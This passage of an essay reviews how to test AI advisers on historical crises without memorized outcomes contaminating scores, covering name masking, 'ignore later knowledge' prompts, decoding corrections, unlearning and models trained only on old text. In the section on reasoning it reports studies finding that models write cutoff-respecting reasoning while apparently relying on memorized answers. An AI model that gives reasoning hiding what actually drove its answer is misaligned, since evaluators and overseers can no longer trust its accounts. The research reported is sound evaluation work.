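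If an adviser scores lower once the names are removed, the tester may conclude that all the lost points came from memory, when some came from understanding who was involved. Wu and colleagues could separate the two effects because they had calls from after the cutoff.

A model can often identify a company even when its name is removed. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified 70 percent of the companies. Removing product names as well only lowered this to 61 percent, and longer extracts made identification easier. Lopez-Lira and colleagues hid names, numbers, places and dates in a call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen. GPT-4o still gave the right company, quarter and year from the remaining text, which was mostly remarks about shipping delays, advertising and the retail network. It also recognised every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

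Thorough masking appears to have worked much better for Wu and colleagues. A standard program that replaced names, dates and numbers with placeholders left 67 percent of the companies recognisable. They also had a language model hide the details, try to identify the company, rewrite the text if it succeeded and start again with heavier masking if necessary, for up to three rounds. This cut the figure to 9 percent. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the same kind of masking, so the difference between the two results probably comes from the material. The 9 percent figure is for a broad range of American companies, in calls held after the model's training had ended. Apple is one of the most written-about companies, and most of its calls were old enough for GPT-4o to have read about them.

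A model that can't name the company may still recognise the period. For example, if an anonymised airline reports losing almost all its passengers, the model can infer that the report dates from the Covid-19 pandemic.

### From companies to crises

Gao and colleagues measured the strongest recall in years of crisis. For share prices, the average *L* peaked at about 0.88 in 2020. For company investment, it peaked in both 2008, the year Lehman Brothers failed, and 2020. This fits the idea that models best recall what people wrote about most, so their recall of Cuba in 1962 should be closer to their recall of Kodak than of an ordinary company on an ordinary day. A tester can adapt the recall query by asking, without a case file, whether the Soviet Union had agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba by the end of October 1962, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the allowed answers. Any current model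 would presumably put nearly all its probability on "yes".

The rest of the method is harder to transfer, because it compares outcomes the model remembers with outcomes it doesn't. If *L* is close to 1 for every question about Cuba, there is nothing to compare. A test would need to include obscure disputes, such as the nine-day one between Venezuela and Uruguay in 1976, and it would need a lot of them. The headline result had a *t*-statistic of 3.64 from 91,357 headlines. Since this statistic grows with the square root of the sample, reaching the usual threshold of about 2 would still take

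91,357 × (2/3.64)² ≈ 27,600 headlines.

Asking five questions about each of 80 crises gives 400 questions, not all of them independent. Detecting the effect of memory might take far fewer forecasts about crises than about shares, because most of a share's daily movement is noise, and remembering how a war scare ended should change a forecast far more than remembering one day's trading. But nobody can say how many forecasts would be enough until someone runs the test.

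Finance also has a steady supply of new test cases, which diplomacy lacks. Markets keep trading after a model's cutoff, and within a year there are thousands of new headlines. The Cuban missile crisis can't be repeated after the cutoff, and the few confrontations that do come later will differ from it in many ways besides their date. The estimate that a third of the apparent skill came from memory shouldn't be applied to crises, because it is an average over many days that the model didn't remember at all.

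Memory could also lower an adviser's score, as it may have done with Allergan. Suppose we ask an adviser, as of 28 September 1938, whether Britain and Germany will be at war by the end of the year. The correct answer is no, because the Munich agreement came two days later. A model that remembers the Second World War well but is unsure of the dates may give war too high a probability.

The biggest difference between crises and ordinary trading days is that accounts of crises usually explain the outcome, while the record of a trading day is mostly a number. Many books about the Cuban missile crisis explain why the blockade worked, for instance because it gave Khrushchev time to reconsider. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that later knowledge affects any task where hindsight would change an analyst's answer, including picking out the important risks or facts in a document. An AI adviser asked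 what Kennedy should do can therefore repeat the historians' reasons as well as their conclusion. The financial studies don't measure this effect because they score predictions, not arguments, but it matters a great deal for recommendations, which testers have to grade on their reasoning.

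## Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest way to deal with a model that knows the outcome is to tell it to ignore what it knows. The tester writes "use only information available before 22 October 1962" above the question and hopes the model will answer as if it had never read about the rest of the crisis. Researchers call this simulated ignorance. Testers can try it with any chatbot, and if it worked, they could use any crisis in history.

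In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and asked them 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. The answers to 201 of the questions were known before April 2024, the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model had probably read them. The answers to the other 276 came after January 2025, the latest cutoff. If the instruction worked, a model would do equally well on both groups, because it would be forecasting the answers in both.

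Without the instruction to ignore what they knew, the models had much better Brier scores (lower is better) on the older questions. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap overall. It closed 91 percent on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, where a difference of 0.111 remained. An adviser that deserved a score of 0.24 on political questions would therefore get about 0.13.

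Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder for a model to suppress. If so, 33 percent is probably too optimistic for the Cuban missile crisis. Even closing the gap completely wouldn't prove that the memory was gone. A model that had memorized the outcome could follow the instruction by lowering its answer from 99 percent to 75, and its average score would then look like that of a forecaster who didn't know what happened.

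### Harder questions or remembered answers

The later questions might simply have been harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. That period came after the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but mostly or entirely before the cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Brier score, late 2024 | Brier score, after both cutoffs |
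|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2024 or January 2025 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that neither model could have read about, but much worse on the late-2024 questions, which only DeepSeek could have read about. If those questions had been easy, GPT-5.1 would have done well on them too. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, not at a shared date.

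Human forecasters on Metaculus found the two main groups about equally hard. Their predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. (The 0.11 seems to come from runs without the instruction, because that gap is nearly twice the one that remained with it.)

Li and colleagues may not have separated the two groups as fully as they describe. One of their examples of an unknown outcome is a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon. It began in November 2024, but they list a January 2025 cutoff for the Gemini model that answered. Remembered answers in the newer group would make the measured gap smaller, though, so this mistake would bias the result against their conclusion.

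### Why clean reasoning doesn't clear an adviser

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a tester might check it for anachronisms. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this. On a sample of 36, GPT-4o and human readers agreed 94 percent of the time about whether the reasoning kept to the cutoff. When models were told to ignore later knowledge and reason step by step, GPT-4o judged that the reasoning kept to the cutoff in 98.8 percent of cases for three models specially trained for reasoning, and in 98.2 percent for the six others.

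The gap remained, and it was larger for the reasoning models. When models answered directly, the gap was 0.086 for reasoning models and 0.064 for the others. With step-by-step reasoning, it was 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues think that training which rewards both obedience and correct answers teaches a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning that leads to an answer it has memorized. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and three models is a small sample.

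Some leaks are easy to catch. Asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, one Gemini model answered 100 percent and mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified, which they did for Finland that March. Another Gemini model gave a 4 percent chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by 1 January 2024. It reasoned that such ceasefires are rare and suggested a starting point of 10 to 20 percent. Nothing in that reasoning comes from after the cutoff. The model may have had a good reason to go below its starting point, or it may have drawn on training data showing that the war continued, and a reader can't tell which. So the absence of later facts in an adviser's reasoning doesn't show that its answer was free of later knowledge.

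### Better wording

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of the instruction affects how well it works. Models used less later knowledge when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. The instruction also worked better before the question than after it. This sensitivity to phrasing suggests that the models did not understand the limit.

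*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) introduced three sets of test questions that later researchers have built on. Telling a model to ignore later events worked fairly well when a question asked directly about one, but much less well when the event only affected the answer. For example, a model told to answer as if football's 2015 Africa Cup of Nations had not yet been moved from Morocco to Equatorial Guinea should name Morocco as the host. Strategic questions are mostly indirect in this way, because an adviser that knows Khrushchev backed down can use that knowledge without mentioning it.

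Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to strengthen the instruction with recall-based prompting. Before answering, the model writes one sentence stating its cutoff and another listing relevant earlier events with their years. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5 to 66.4 percent, whereas ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25.1 percent. Asai and colleagues suspect longer reasoning brings up events from after the cutoff.

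Asai and colleagues also tested the method on 900 wars, battles and other events from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first. They set the cutoff between zero and nine years before each event's year and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. Llama 3.3 correctly answered "no" 72 percent of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5 percent with both extra sentences. But "no" was always the right answer, so a model that denied every event would have scored 100 percent. Denying that a war ever happened also doesn't show that a model could forecast it without using its memory. Asai and colleagues warn that their method can't guarantee true forgetting.

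### Training a model to respect the date

Ding and colleagues trained two small models to criticise answers. A stronger model wrote comments on sample answers, pointing out any facts from after the cutoff, and the small models learned to write similar comments. When the small models later answered questions themselves, their average leakage rates were 42 and 38 percentage points lower than those of the comparison methods.

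Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, used rewards. The model writes several answers to each question, each with a dated list of evidence, and a program counts the items from after the cutoff. If any answer in the group contains a late item, each answer earns a reward of

exp(−0.5*n*),

where *n* is its number of late items. An answer with none earns 1, and an answer with one earns about 0.61. Only when the whole group is clean does the training reward accuracy. Zhang and Stadie tested the method on American shares around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, basketball players' salaries and court cases. Leakage fell from between 2 and 13 percent to between 0.6 and 3.7 percent, and accuracy improved on some tasks.

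Both results count only leaks that appear in the text, so the objection about clean reasoning still stands. The second method may even make the problem worse. Its training questions are about past events whose outcomes the model may remember, and a model can earn every reward by answering from memory and citing only old evidence. Zhang and Stadie attribute the better accuracy to better use of that evidence. They may be right, but silent use of memory would look the same.

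### Subtracting the memory

A different approach changes how the model picks its words. Before writing each word, a language model gives every possible next word a score. FINCAD, the method in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, runs the model twice. One run gets the full evidence. The other gets only the company's name, the date, the task and an instruction designed to bring out whatever the model remembers. FINCAD then combines the two:

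adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the evidence − α × score from memory

Suppose "buy" scores 3 with the evidence and 4 from memory, while "sell" scores 2.5 with the evidence and 1 from memory. The uncorrected model buys. With α at 0.5, "buy" falls to 2.5 and "sell" rises to 3.25, so the corrected model sells. FINCAD sets α separately for each company and date. It prompts the model to complete a phrase about which way the share price moved afterwards, and raises α when the model is more confident about that date than it usually is about that company.

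The tests used five fairly small models trading the shares of Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B, turned a simulated $100,000 into $1,089,000 by trading Nvidia from 2010 to 2020. With the correction, it ended with only $237,000. The largest average reduction for any model was 67 percent. In 2025, after the models' cutoffs, the correction changed the results of the three larger models very little, as it should if it mainly removes memory.

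A further test ranked eleven models by their trading performance in 2010–2020 and again in 2025. The rank correlation between the two periods, which would be 1 if the orders matched exactly, rose from 0.779 to 0.846 with FINCAD. Hiding the companies' names lowered it to 0.547, and a more forceful instruction to ignore the future lowered it to 0.482. A tester choosing between advisers would have done better with the original instruction than with the more forceful one. But the gain from FINCAD is small and rests on eleven models and a single later year.

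Lower profits don't prove that only memory was removed, because damaging a model's reasoning also lowers them. With a fixed correction, one model lost 21 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, although most models changed little on average. FINCAD also needs the model's scores for each possible next word, which the provider of a commercial model may not release. For October 1962, it would have to remove knowledge of how the Cuban missile crisis ended while keeping legitimate knowledge about Khrushchev. There is also no series of similar crises from which to measure the model's usual level of confidence.

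Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small models to steer a large one. They train one small model on the later knowledge and the other on material the large model may keep:

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (small model without the later knowledge − small model with it)

The method lowers the large model's score for a word when only the small model with later knowledge favours it, and leaves the score unchanged when the two small models agree. Merchant and Levy tested this on news articles and on 41 company mergers that a Google model remembered, including Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard. They asked the model which companies the buyer might consider as of the end of the year before each deal. With the correction, the model named the real target significantly less often, and its score on a general knowledge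 test hardly fell. In a third test, the method reduced an outdated preference in the model's choice of airline shares.

An adviser that names the real answer less often may still forecast poorly, because the correction could push its probability of a Soviet withdrawal from Cuba well below what the evidence of 22 October 1962 supported. Another version of the method bans the most suspicious words completely, which increases this risk. The tester also has to collect the material the adviser should forget, and for Cuba that includes books whose chapters mix what Kennedy knew with what historians found out later.

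### Deleting the memory

Unlearning changes the model's weights so that it no longer gives certain information. The standard for success is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, which *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) sets out for programs that forecast markets. Even in these programs, a single date can affect the forecaster in four ways, including through overlapping five-day returns and the developers' choice of settings. Removing the ending of the missile crisis from a language model would be harder, because thousands of accounts include it.

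*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that unlearning often suppresses knowledge without deleting it. To look for what remains, the paper compares a model's internal activity when it reads a question with and without the identifying names. The differences in activity tend to point in similar directions when the questions are about a subject the model knows, but they scatter when the questions are about invented authors. The method distinguished Harry Potter from the invented authors in all ten models checked.

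They then used five unlearning methods on three models to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. Hints in the prompt tended to recover more of this knowledge where the differences still pointed in similar directions, with a correlation of about 0.5. The pattern varied across other recovery methods. A model that no longer answers questions about October 1962 may therefore still have information in its weights about how the crisis ended, which could affect its forecast.

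Zhang and Stadie also point out that the same fact can be forbidden in one question and necessary in another, depending on the date. An adviser placed on 22 October must not know that a U-2 will be shot down on the 27th, but one placed on the 28th has to know it. A test covering 80 crises might therefore need 80 separately altered models.

None of these studies tested its correction on forecasts about a famous political crisis. The closest tests were those in which Asai and colleagues asked models to deny wars and battles, and Zhang and Stadie had models rank shares as the pandemic began. If the memory can't be removed, a tester can still try to estimate its effect and adjust the score.

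### A memo about Iran

Alex de Waal, a researcher at Tufts University, describes trying simulated ignorance on a real decision in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* After the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran, he asked Claude to write a memo from the national security adviser to the president about the possible outcomes of joining the attack. The prompt began by limiting Claude to public material from "on or before February 26, 2026".

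Claude produced its memo in about four minutes. The memo predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, without waiting for the military situation to become clear. It put the chance of a rapid political collapse in Iran at 10 to 15 percent, a prolonged regional war at 40 to 50 percent, and a stalemate that strengthened hardliners at 35 to 45 percent. It treated a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards as speculative. De Waal checked that all the sources were dated 26 February or earlier, and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

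The instruction was one of the better kind, explicit and placed first, but it isn't enough to show that the memo was foresight. De Waal would also have to name the version of Claude and show that its training text ended before the attack. It probably did, because the post was online by 27 March 2026, at most a month after the date in the prompt, and developers usually need longer than that to train and release a model.

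Web search is a more serious worry. If Claude could search, it may have read reports of the war and cited only older pages, so the dates of the cited sources are weak evidence of what it had read. De Waal would need a log of every search and every page returned, with copies of the pages as they appeared that day, because a page with an old date can contain later news. If search was off, he would need to say so and explain where the sources came from.

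The prompt may also have revealed part of what happened. It specified that the attack would start with the assassination of Iran's Supreme Leader, and asked how Iran "will retaliate". If de Waal took the assassination detail from news of the attack, no setting in Claude could have kept it out. He would also have to say whether this was the only memo he generated.

Even with all this, the prediction about Hormuz would be weak evidence of unusual skill, because Iran had been threatening for decades to close the strait. The analyst David Rothkopf claims that Trump knew of a war game that predicted the closure, according to Raw Story's *Trump ignored 'war game' scenario evidence that predicted Hormuz strait crisis*. The memo's two most likely scenarios also overlap, since a long war could end in a stalemate that strengthens hardliners. De Waal would need definitions and deadlines to score them.

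A dated record avoids most of these questions. Just World Educational's *The Iran Crisis, #2* (2026) is the transcript of an interview with Bill Quandt, who worked in the White House under presidents of both parties. The interview took place on 26 February itself, so his predictions cannot have drawn on later news. For an AI adviser, the nearest equivalent would be to rerun de Waal's test on a version of Claude whose training ended before the attack, with search turned off and a prompt that lists several ways to attack Iran as well as the option not to attack.

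## Using models trained only on earlier text

An older version of Claude would work for a crisis in 2026, but no version has training data that ends before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. For that crisis, someone has to train a new model from scratch, using only text from before a chosen date. Builders of these time-sliced models often call them vintage or history models. If the builders kept all later text out, the model contains no information about the outcome to suppress or delete.

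Several models trained only on earlier text now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens. Researchers at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens. According to daily.dev, it has separate versions whose training text stops in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A tester could ask the 1913 version about the July 1914 crisis, or the 1933 version about the 1938 Munich crisis if the case file covered the five years in between.

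Finance researchers have built families of models with training cutoffs one year apart. ChronoGPT, by He, Lv and colleagues, has versions with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. *DatedGPT* has twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens.

### From the library shelf to the training text

Builders start by collecting documents with known dates. Levine and colleagues used books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions, and stopped at the end of 1930 because most later works are still under copyright in the United States. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and most of the text dates from 1800 to 1900. A model with a 1913 cutoff can therefore be trained mostly on nineteenth-century books.

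Software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcribers are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

Removing later text is harder because library dates are unreliable. A catalogue may date a journal by its first issue, so volumes published decades later pass the filter. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such volumes. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a Chinese model on text from before 1840 and first dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This method matched the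 surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu rebuilt the collection with much more cleaning, but closing notes from 1914 and 1921 still got through, and one medical classic kept 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Searching for modern words catches some of this material but also raises false alarms. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, a project on Polish text up to 1918, Kocur (2026) found that "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, that a loan made in 1908 ran until 1968, and that an encyclopedia's "1989" was a misreading of 1289.

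The training uses standard methods and, at these model sizes, takes little compute. Liu trained a model of nearly a billion parameters in 21 hours on one processor.

### Teaching it to answer questions

The examples used to turn a text predictor into an assistant usually come from modern people or models, which could bring back the knowledge that the builders removed. Levine and colleagues took their first examples for talkie from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones it preferred. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last examples came from conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

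Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically. After training on it, an earlier version answered in the style of a listicle. Training a strategic adviser this way could also pass on some hindsight, even if no later event is mentioned, because a judge from 2026 may give higher ratings to advice that later events have proved right.

Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for their example answers. Every word had to come from a single passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this", and a program threw out answers that broke the rule. But Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked for later knowledge. The model trained on about a thousand such examples followed instructions significantly worse than talkie. A version trained on 287,860 examples did about as well as talkie on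 three of four measures.

### Checking the cutoff

The usual check measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of dated events. A language model gives a probability to each next token, so a tester can work out the probability it gives to a whole description. The surprise, in bits per byte, is

−log₂(probability of the description) / (its length in bytes).

If a model assigns a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, the surprise is 1.5 bits per byte. Descriptions of events covered in the model's training text should score lower than descriptions of other events.

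Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise could also mean that descriptions of recent events are harder for any model to predict, so the check needs a modern model for comparison. Luo and colleagues made this comparison using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose around the cutoff for the period models, but for Meta's Llama 3.1 it stayed flat and then fell slightly for recent events.

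Liu's more careful version of the check uses a court history of the years 1645 to 1911, compiled after 1911. Liu divided the period model's surprise by a modern model's, then compared events after 1840 with events up to 1820. By this measure, the later events were 1.38 times as surprising. For four other modern models, the figure was between 0.99 and 1.01. Liu then trained two smaller models that were identical except that one's training text also included later court records and some later books. The extra text lowered the figure from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records start.

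This is good evidence that a model's surprise indicates which years its training text covers. It also shows that the effective cutoff was nearer 1820 than 1840, because the main court chronicles in the training text stopped in 1820. Much of what people write about a year appears later, so a model trained only on text up to October 1962 would have little information about that summer, and the case file would have to supply the rest.

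But the check misses small leaks. Liu found that none of the tests would have detected the notes and prefaces added later that were still in the training text, and one such note can reveal how a crisis ended.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. When answers had to give the right year and some correct detail, talkie was correct on 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff and none after it. TypewriterLM was correct on 6.2 percent before and 0.1 percent after. With looser marking, talkie's figures were 53.3 and 0.9 percent, and TypewriterLM's were 20.3 and 0.6 percent. A low score on later events is weak evidence against leakage when a model also fails on most earlier events, because its training text may include later events that it can't recall.

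### What talkie knows about the 1930s

Levine and colleagues call models like theirs "contamination-free by construction", but they also report that some later text got into talkie's training data. Asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed three of his laws, two of them with the wrong year. The 13-billion-parameter version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A filter that looked for telltale phrases had missed some of the documents containing this information.

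Yet talkie's answers can show no knowledge of the war at all. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when someone asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It did warn of possible clashes between China and Japan or between Italy and Yugoslavia. A tester who saw only this answer would probably conclude that talkie had not been trained on any text about the war. If talkie had predicted war with Germany instead, nobody could tell whether it had inferred this from earlier text or picked it up from later text that leaked into its training data.

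### The same headlines with and without hindsight

Yearly models let researchers compare clean and contaminated predictions on the same questions. *DatedGPT* used 61,290 headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024. The clean test gave each headline to the model whose training text ended the year before, while the contaminated test gave every headline to the latest model. The figures show how much higher the next day's return was, in hundredths of a percentage point, when the model's assessment of the news was one standard deviation more favorable.

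| Model | Clean | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, tuned to follow instructions | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| DatedGPT, untuned | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| PIT, a rival family with 4 billion parameters, untuned | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| PIT, tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 |

Later training text raised the figure by between 10 and 64 percent. ChronoGPT barely predicted returns in either test.

*DatedGPT* also estimates a "lookahead premium" from the equation

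*r* = *a* + *β*₁*s*(clean) + *β*₂[*s*(late) − *s*(clean)] + error,

where *r* is the next day's return, *s* is each model's reading of the headline and *a* allows for differences between companies and days. If *β*₂ is above zero, the late model adds information that the clean one lacks. For the tuned DatedGPT model, this premium was 26.4 hundredths of a percent per standard deviation, with a *t*-statistic of 10.65.

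Some of that may not be hindsight. Two imperfect models make different mistakes, so adding a second model's reading of a headline can improve a prediction even if neither model has information about the future. The later models are also slightly better in general, with average scores on general tests rising from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 one. A fairer estimate would subtract the gain from adding a second model trained only on earlier text. The simple comparison in the table avoids the effect of combining models, but it still includes the effect of the later models being better.

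The clean DatedGPT model did nearly as well (28.3 against 29.5) as a Llama model more than twice its size whose training data probably included the outcomes. A small clean model can therefore be useful for a narrow job such as classifying headlines, but advising on a blockade is a much broader job.

### Too weak to stand in for the adviser

The table compares some of these models with two ordinary ones on the harder set of questions from a school science test, where guessing scores about 25 percent.

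| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 36% |
| ChronoGPT, latest version | 2024 | At most 4 billion | 28% |
| DatedGPT, latest version | 2024 | 1.3 billion | 35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 52% |

Part of the gap exists because the tests are in modern English. Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in 19th-century prose. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66 to 54 percent, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36 to 40 percent and talkie scored 52 percent. But Qwen3-4B is a small model, so matching it would still leave talkie far behind any system a government would consider.

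Length is another problem. TypewriterLM can take in only 8,192 tokens at a time, or roughly 6,000 words, and a case file with every issue of Kennedy's daily intelligence summary from July to October would be much longer. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which used talkie to study how people see the past, relied on short, structured tasks partly because talkie is worse than leading models at keeping a long conversation coherent.

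If talkie fails to foresee a war, a leader learns almost nothing about whether a much stronger adviser would have foreseen it. If it succeeds, the leader learns more about the question than about the adviser, because when even a weak model with no hindsight repeatedly gets something right, the evidence for it was probably there at the time. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes the accuracy of its clean models as a conservative lower bound on what people could have forecast. Testers can also use a clean model as a statistical control when they estimate how much a stronger model remembers.

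Kakhbod and Li (2025), in *NoLBERT*, recommend choosing case by case between powerful models and clean ones, which are trained only on earlier text. They prefer large models for tasks such as summarising a document and see an advantage in clean ones for predicting what the document doesn't contain, but a strategic adviser has to do both.

More text would help, but there may not be enough of it. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A trillion tokens is roughly four times what talkie had and 19 times what TypewriterLM had. By the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which Kocur uses and talkie matches exactly, it would suit a model with about 50 billion parameters. Training that model would take about 15 times as much computing as talkie did, because the computing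 needed grows with parameters times tokens.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so this larger model would still be nearly four years behind the systems of October 2026. For a period version of a leading model, the gap in tokens would therefore be at least fourfold. Developers can reuse the same text, but Kocur found that a second pass helped only about half as much as adding parameters.

### Models for October 1962 and September 2008

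American copyright on works published in 1962 can last until the end of 2057, though many owners lost it early by not renewing it. A builder who needs text still under copyright could license newspaper archives. Luo and colleagues mention that Suproteem Sarkar has already trained models on American newspapers with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, a range that includes the Cuban missile crisis. But the models have only 110 million parameters and are designed for analysing text, so they couldn't write a memo advising Kennedy.

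A test on the collapse of Lehman Brothers could use one of ChronoGPT's yearly versions, whose training text stops before 2008, but ChronoGPT is one of the weakest models in the table. The web pages used to train DatedGPT start in 2013, too late for this test.

Public text also leaves out most of what officials read. Developers can add government papers released later. Kakhbod and Li, for example, trained a small model on text from 1976 to 1995 that included transcripts of the Fed's rate-setting meetings. But published collections can favour papers that turned out to matter, such as McCone's cables, and a model trained on them would overestimate how much officials in Washington were thinking about missiles.

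### Inherited doctrine

Even a model trained on no later text might give bad advice, because it has absorbed the official thinking of its time. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses three Cold War crises to argue this. In October 1962, it says, American doctrine did not allow Soviet weapons so close to home, and almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes. An AI trained on that doctrine might have chosen to destroy the missiles in Cuba before they were ready.

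In September 1983 Soviet sensors mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Doctrine called for immediate retaliation, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm because a real attack would have been much larger. That November, Soviet forces readied real nuclear weapons during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. An American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against doing the same. According to Brookings, an AI trained on standard procedure would probably have recommended at least a nuclear alert.

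Nobody has run this thought experiment on a period model. Some evidence suggests that such models absorb the attitudes of their time. Kocur's Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements, and talkie produces the claim, common in 1930, that nations had had enough of war. But a period's text contains more than its doctrine. Petrov's point that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles was ordinary strategic logic, and a model trained on a wide range of text could have produced it too. Brookings itself accepts that a very good AI might have advised restraint.

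People inherit doctrine as well. Brookings attributes Kennedy's caution in the Cuban missile crisis to his war service and the Bay of Pigs, but he too leaned towards an air strike before he changed his mind. The useful test would be to give a model trained only on earlier text the case file one day at a time and see whether its recommendation also changed.

The argument also counts against testing modern advisers on old crises. A model trained in 2026 has been trained on sixty years of praise for Kennedy's restraint, so its recommendation of a blockade matches the accepted view of its own time. That gives no evidence that it would question the doctrine of 2026, which a leader may need it to do. Using the Cuban crisis to test whether an AI can depart from the consensus in its training text requires a model trained on nothing later than 1962.

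### Does foresight grow with size?

Testers might be able to compensate for the weakness of clean models by training a series of them in different sizes. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting improves as models get larger and worsens for more distant events. A tester could train several sizes at each of Ranke-4B's five cutoffs and plot the Brier score against size. If the score improved steadily, the tester might be able to use the curve to estimate how well a clean model as large as the leader's adviser would do.

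Parts of this already exist. Kocur trained models of 47, 107 and 349 million parameters on the same text, for about $104 in all, but measured how well they predicted text rather than events. The DatedGPT models were each trained on about the same amount of text, whatever their cutoff, so those with later cutoffs can't do better just because they had more training text.

The curve would have to extend far, from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer to models whose developers rarely publish their size. If the small models do no better than always giving the base rate, there may be no curve to extend. Leading models also get part of their ability from training on reasoning after pretraining, and a period model would need a version of that training free of modern knowledge.

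Leaks of later text are a more serious problem because they can look like foresight. Larger models recall more of what they have read, including the few misdated pages that got through the filters. Luo and colleagues found leaks mainly in talkie and TypewriterLM, the two largest models they tested, and expect the problem to get worse with scale. Forecasts could therefore improve as models get larger, even if the models are no better at predicting events they haven't read about.

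Testers could check for leaks from later text by including questions that no amount of insight could answer, such as which airship will burn in 1937. If a larger model with a 1929 cutoff does better than a smaller one on those questions too, its training text includes material written after 1929.

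## Disguising a crisis or building an equivalent one

Models trained only on text from before a crisis contain no record of its outcome, but they are too weak to stand in for a modern adviser. A tester can instead keep the strong adviser and change the crisis until the adviser no longer recognises it. In a disguised case, the tester rewrites a real crisis with different names, dates and other details, much as finance researchers hid company names. A structurally equivalent case is an invented crisis that gives the actors the same options, incentives and information as the real one but shares none of its surface details.

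### July 1914 without the names

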